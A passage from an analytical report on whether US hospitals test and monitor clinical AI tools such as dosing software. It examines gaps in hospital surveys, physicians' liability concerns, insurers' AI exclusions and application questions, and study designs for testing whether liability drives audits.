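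Part of the gap may come from the way health systems answer the survey. The question accepts data from "your hospital or health system", so a system that ran one test at its flagship hospital could answer yes for 20 hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate of testing for accuracy and for bias, 83% in 2024 and 85% in 2023, while other hospitals test for accuracy far more often than for bias. The matching figures suggest that a few large chains may have given the same answers for all their hospitals.

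### What a positive answer leaves out

A warfarin clinic could truthfully say that it evaluated its dosing software for accuracy if it ran the software on 100 old records in 2022, found that a fifth of the doses were wrong and did nothing. So could a clinic that has pharmacists review 20 random recommendations a week and investigates whenever the CUSUM chart crosses its threshold.

The survey doesn't cover how many cases the hospital reviewed, who decided which recommendations were right, what error rate it found, whether it changed anything, or how physicians responded to the advice. A hospital could report that it had tested every model and still not know whether its physicians were accepting wrong doses.

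A hospital that has tested "most models" may not have tested the ones that matter. If it has tested 18 of its 20, the other two might be the ones that recommend doses.

The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) has the same weakness. One item covers evaluation or monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact" after deployment, so a hospital that checked only for bias would give the same answer as one that counted bleeds among its patients.

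The answers about responsibility are also hard to interpret. ONC found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. These hospitals may have several layers of checking, or they may have nobody clearly in charge, which is the problem Owens and colleagues found.

In its *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), the American Hospital Association told the federal health department that hospitals "continually assess the strengths and limitations of all AI models they use". This description was generous, since in the association's own 2024 survey only 58% of hospitals using predictive models said they had monitored or re-evaluated most of them after deployment.

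### What physicians say about liability

Physicians could press hospitals to audit if they feared taking the blame for untested software. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. The association reports in its press release that 81% use AI in their practices, but in the survey report 72% used at least one tool and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. Much of this use also has little to do with treatment advice. Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

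Physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of physicians put them first. Surveillance after a product reaches the market, including technology audits, was close behind at 3.4. They also listed coverage under standard malpractice insurance among their main requirements for adopting an AI tool.

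The AMA campaigns for limits on physicians' liability and chose the seven options, so the ranking isn't neutral evidence that liability is physicians' greatest worry. But it does suggest that many physicians want both audits and legal clarity. Of the physicians surveyed, 85% also wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it.

German physicians had similar worries before chatbots became common. For *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 of them from February 2021 to January 2022, and 82.5% were concerned about liability for errors. Asked who should be held responsible for a wrong treatment decision involving AI, 66.1% chose physicians, 52.4% manufacturers and 39.2% hospitals (they could choose more than one). Most respondents were radiologists, and the researchers recruited largely through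 professional societies and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for German physicians in general.

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025), 42 psychiatrists and family physicians in one US health system discussed hypothetical cases, including one in which software used a patient's genes to help choose a drug. They thought the software might find the right antidepressant sooner, but feared that such tools could misguide their judgement and expose them to legal liability. The physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed had similar fears.

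Clinicians in Jordan linked blame and testing more directly. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026). The interviewees' trust in AI depended on local validation, the institution's endorsement and clear accountability, and they were particularly worried about doses and drug interactions. The researchers concluded that hospitals need policies on how staff document, challenge and override AI advice.

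The surveys and interviews are good evidence that clinicians worry about liability, but they don't show that any hospital started an audit because its physicians were worried.

### What insurers exclude and ask

A hospital's malpractice insurance covers injuries from medical care, while its general liability insurance covers accidents such as a visitor's fall. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to the general liability policy, a claim over a wrong warfarin dose may be unaffected, because such claims normally fall under the malpractice policy.

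Verisk, which drafts standard wording that insurers can adopt, has written AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it might take some time to learn how widely insurers were using such exclusions. A Verisk vice president said he was having more conversations with insurers about them, but that new exclusions tend to attract a lot of interest. Insurers may also be interested in an exclusion without adding it to a hospital's policy.

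The law firm Fenwick describes less conspicuous changes at 2026 renewals. Some insurers have changed definitions or application questions, raised premiums, or excluded liability arising from AI outputs or from other companies' AI tools. The broadest wording, an "absolute" AI exclusion, could lead to disputes over claims with only a remote connection to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that a policyholder might defeat even a clearly worded exclusion if enforcing it would remove all the cover. Both are advice to businesses in general. Fenwick sells legal services, and the Bloomberg Government article urges readers to work with coverage lawyers, so neither is likely to understate the danger.

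An underwriter's questions are more relevant to auditing. In Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, a Westfield Specialty executive who handles cyber and professional liability said the company used to ask whether and how a client used AI. It now also asks which models the client uses, how it chose them, and what checks ensure that the results are accurate and verifiable.

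A hospital could answer that last question by describing a sound audit or just by naming a committee. The insurer would learn more by asking for the number of cases reviewed and the error rate. The hospital would have to answer carefully, because an insurer may contest a claim if the hospital misdescribed its checks when it applied for cover.

Insurance terms can change whether an audit pays for itself. In the earlier example, an $80,000 audit prevents $200,000 in compensation each year.

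| Insurance terms | What the hospital saves by auditing | Result after paying for the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital pays the first $50,000 a year, and the premium ignores audits | $50,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| The same, with a $40,000 premium credit for auditing | $90,000 | Gains $10,000 |
| The policy excludes all AI claims | $200,000 | Gains $120,000 |

An exclusion gives the hospital the strongest incentive in this example, but it is a bad way to encourage audits. A small hospital might be unable to pay an injured patient without insurance, or might stop using software that was helping people. A credit is safer for patients if the insurer checks the audit and doesn't reward a hospital just for having a policy document.

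To set a fair credit, an insurer would need to know how much audits reduce claims. Exclusions and application questions show what insurers worry about, not what they have paid. Closed-claim records would be far better evidence if they recorded whether the physician had seen AI advice, whether she followed it and what checks the hospital had made. Articles about AI in malpractice insurance may not concern such claims. For instance, Waszak and Lipham's *AI in Medical Professional Liability* discusses insurers' own growing use of AI, which in the wider industry includes automated underwriting.

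### Whether liability causes audits

The AHA's letter to the health department, the most direct statement from hospitals about liability, calls the lack of clarity about it "a significant barrier to provider adoption of AI tools". It doesn't describe liability as a reason to audit. The letter is a lobbying document, so it may exaggerate the problem, but the deterrent effect it describes could easily mislead researchers.

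Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals use AI and 40 of those audit it, a rate of 50%. If 20 of the hospitals that don't audit then stop using AI for fear of lawsuits, the rate rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%, without any extra auditing. Researchers studying liability would therefore have to count audits among all hospitals, not just those that use AI. They would also have to allow for hospitals that audit less because they fear having to disclose the records.

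Hospitals' resources explain the differences in testing better than liability does. Independent hospitals and members of large systems in the same state face much the same malpractice law, yet nationally 41% of independent hospitals test for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in large systems. Liability could still contribute, since a large system has more money to lose and more lawyers to warn it. But the 28-point gap between hospitals with different suppliers of health records is more likely due to better testing tools, or to the kind of hospital that buys from the leading supplier, than to fear of lawsuits.

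The best hint that liability motivates hospitals to audit is the low audit rate at government-owned hospitals, because many states limit lawsuits against public bodies. But public hospitals may also have less money and fewer specialists, so this comparison can't separate the effect of liability from the effect of resources.

Other motives should leave different traces:

- A hospital that tests mainly to decide what to buy should do most of its testing before or soon after the purchase. The higher rate for accuracy (71%) than for evaluation after deployment (58%) is consistent with this.
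- Concern for patients should lead hospitals to test the most dangerous software first, but fear of lawsuits should do the same. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test locally than those using them for outpatient follow-up, which fits both.
- Reputation should matter most where patients can choose between several hospitals.
- Accreditation should produce a rise after new standards appear. The Joint Commission's certification can't explain the increase between 2023 and 2024, because HIT Consultant (2026) dates its launch to June 2026.

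That increase was larger for bias (13 percentage points) than for accuracy (8 points). The federal government issued its rule on discriminatory decision-support tools in 2024, so regulation may have contributed, but two years of data without a comparison group aren't enough to show that it did. The share of hospitals testing at least a few models for bias rose only from 73% to 74%. Hospitals that already tested for bias were mostly extending the tests to more of their models.

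A change in one state's malpractice law would allow a better test. Suppose a state removes its cap on damages, and the share of its hospitals that review random samples of AI treatment advice rises from 30% to 42%. In similar states that keep their caps, the share rises from 30% to 39%. The estimated effect of the change in law is (42 − 30) − (39 − 30) = 3 percentage points, and the other 9 points of the increase would probably have happened without it.

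Researchers could strengthen this test by also tracking audits of software that can't injure anyone, such as scheduling tools. If those audits rose as much as audits of dosing tools, malpractice liability would be an unlikely cause of the increase. The test would still need data from many states. Thousands of hospitals answer the survey, but those in one state share the same law, and those in one chain may share an audit policy.

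A second test is to compare hospitals by when they renew their insurance. If an insurer starts asking for audit results in January, hospitals that renew that month are asked almost a year before those that renew in December. If the January group starts auditing first, the insurer's request is a likely reason, since both groups face the same accreditors and publicity.

The national analyses have not made these comparisons. Everson et al. and Richwine et al. accounted for hospital characteristics such as size, ownership and finances, but not for malpractice law or insurance terms. The AHA sells the survey data, so researchers could add each state's malpractice law. They would still need a better measure of auditing than the survey's questions about evaluation.

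The 2026 survey covers testing for bias, so it provides a baseline from before California's SB 503 takes effect on 1 January 2027. If testing rises faster in California than elsewhere after that, it would be evidence that hospitals respond to a legal duty to monitor, but not that they respond to the threat of a malpractice claim, which California hospitals already face.
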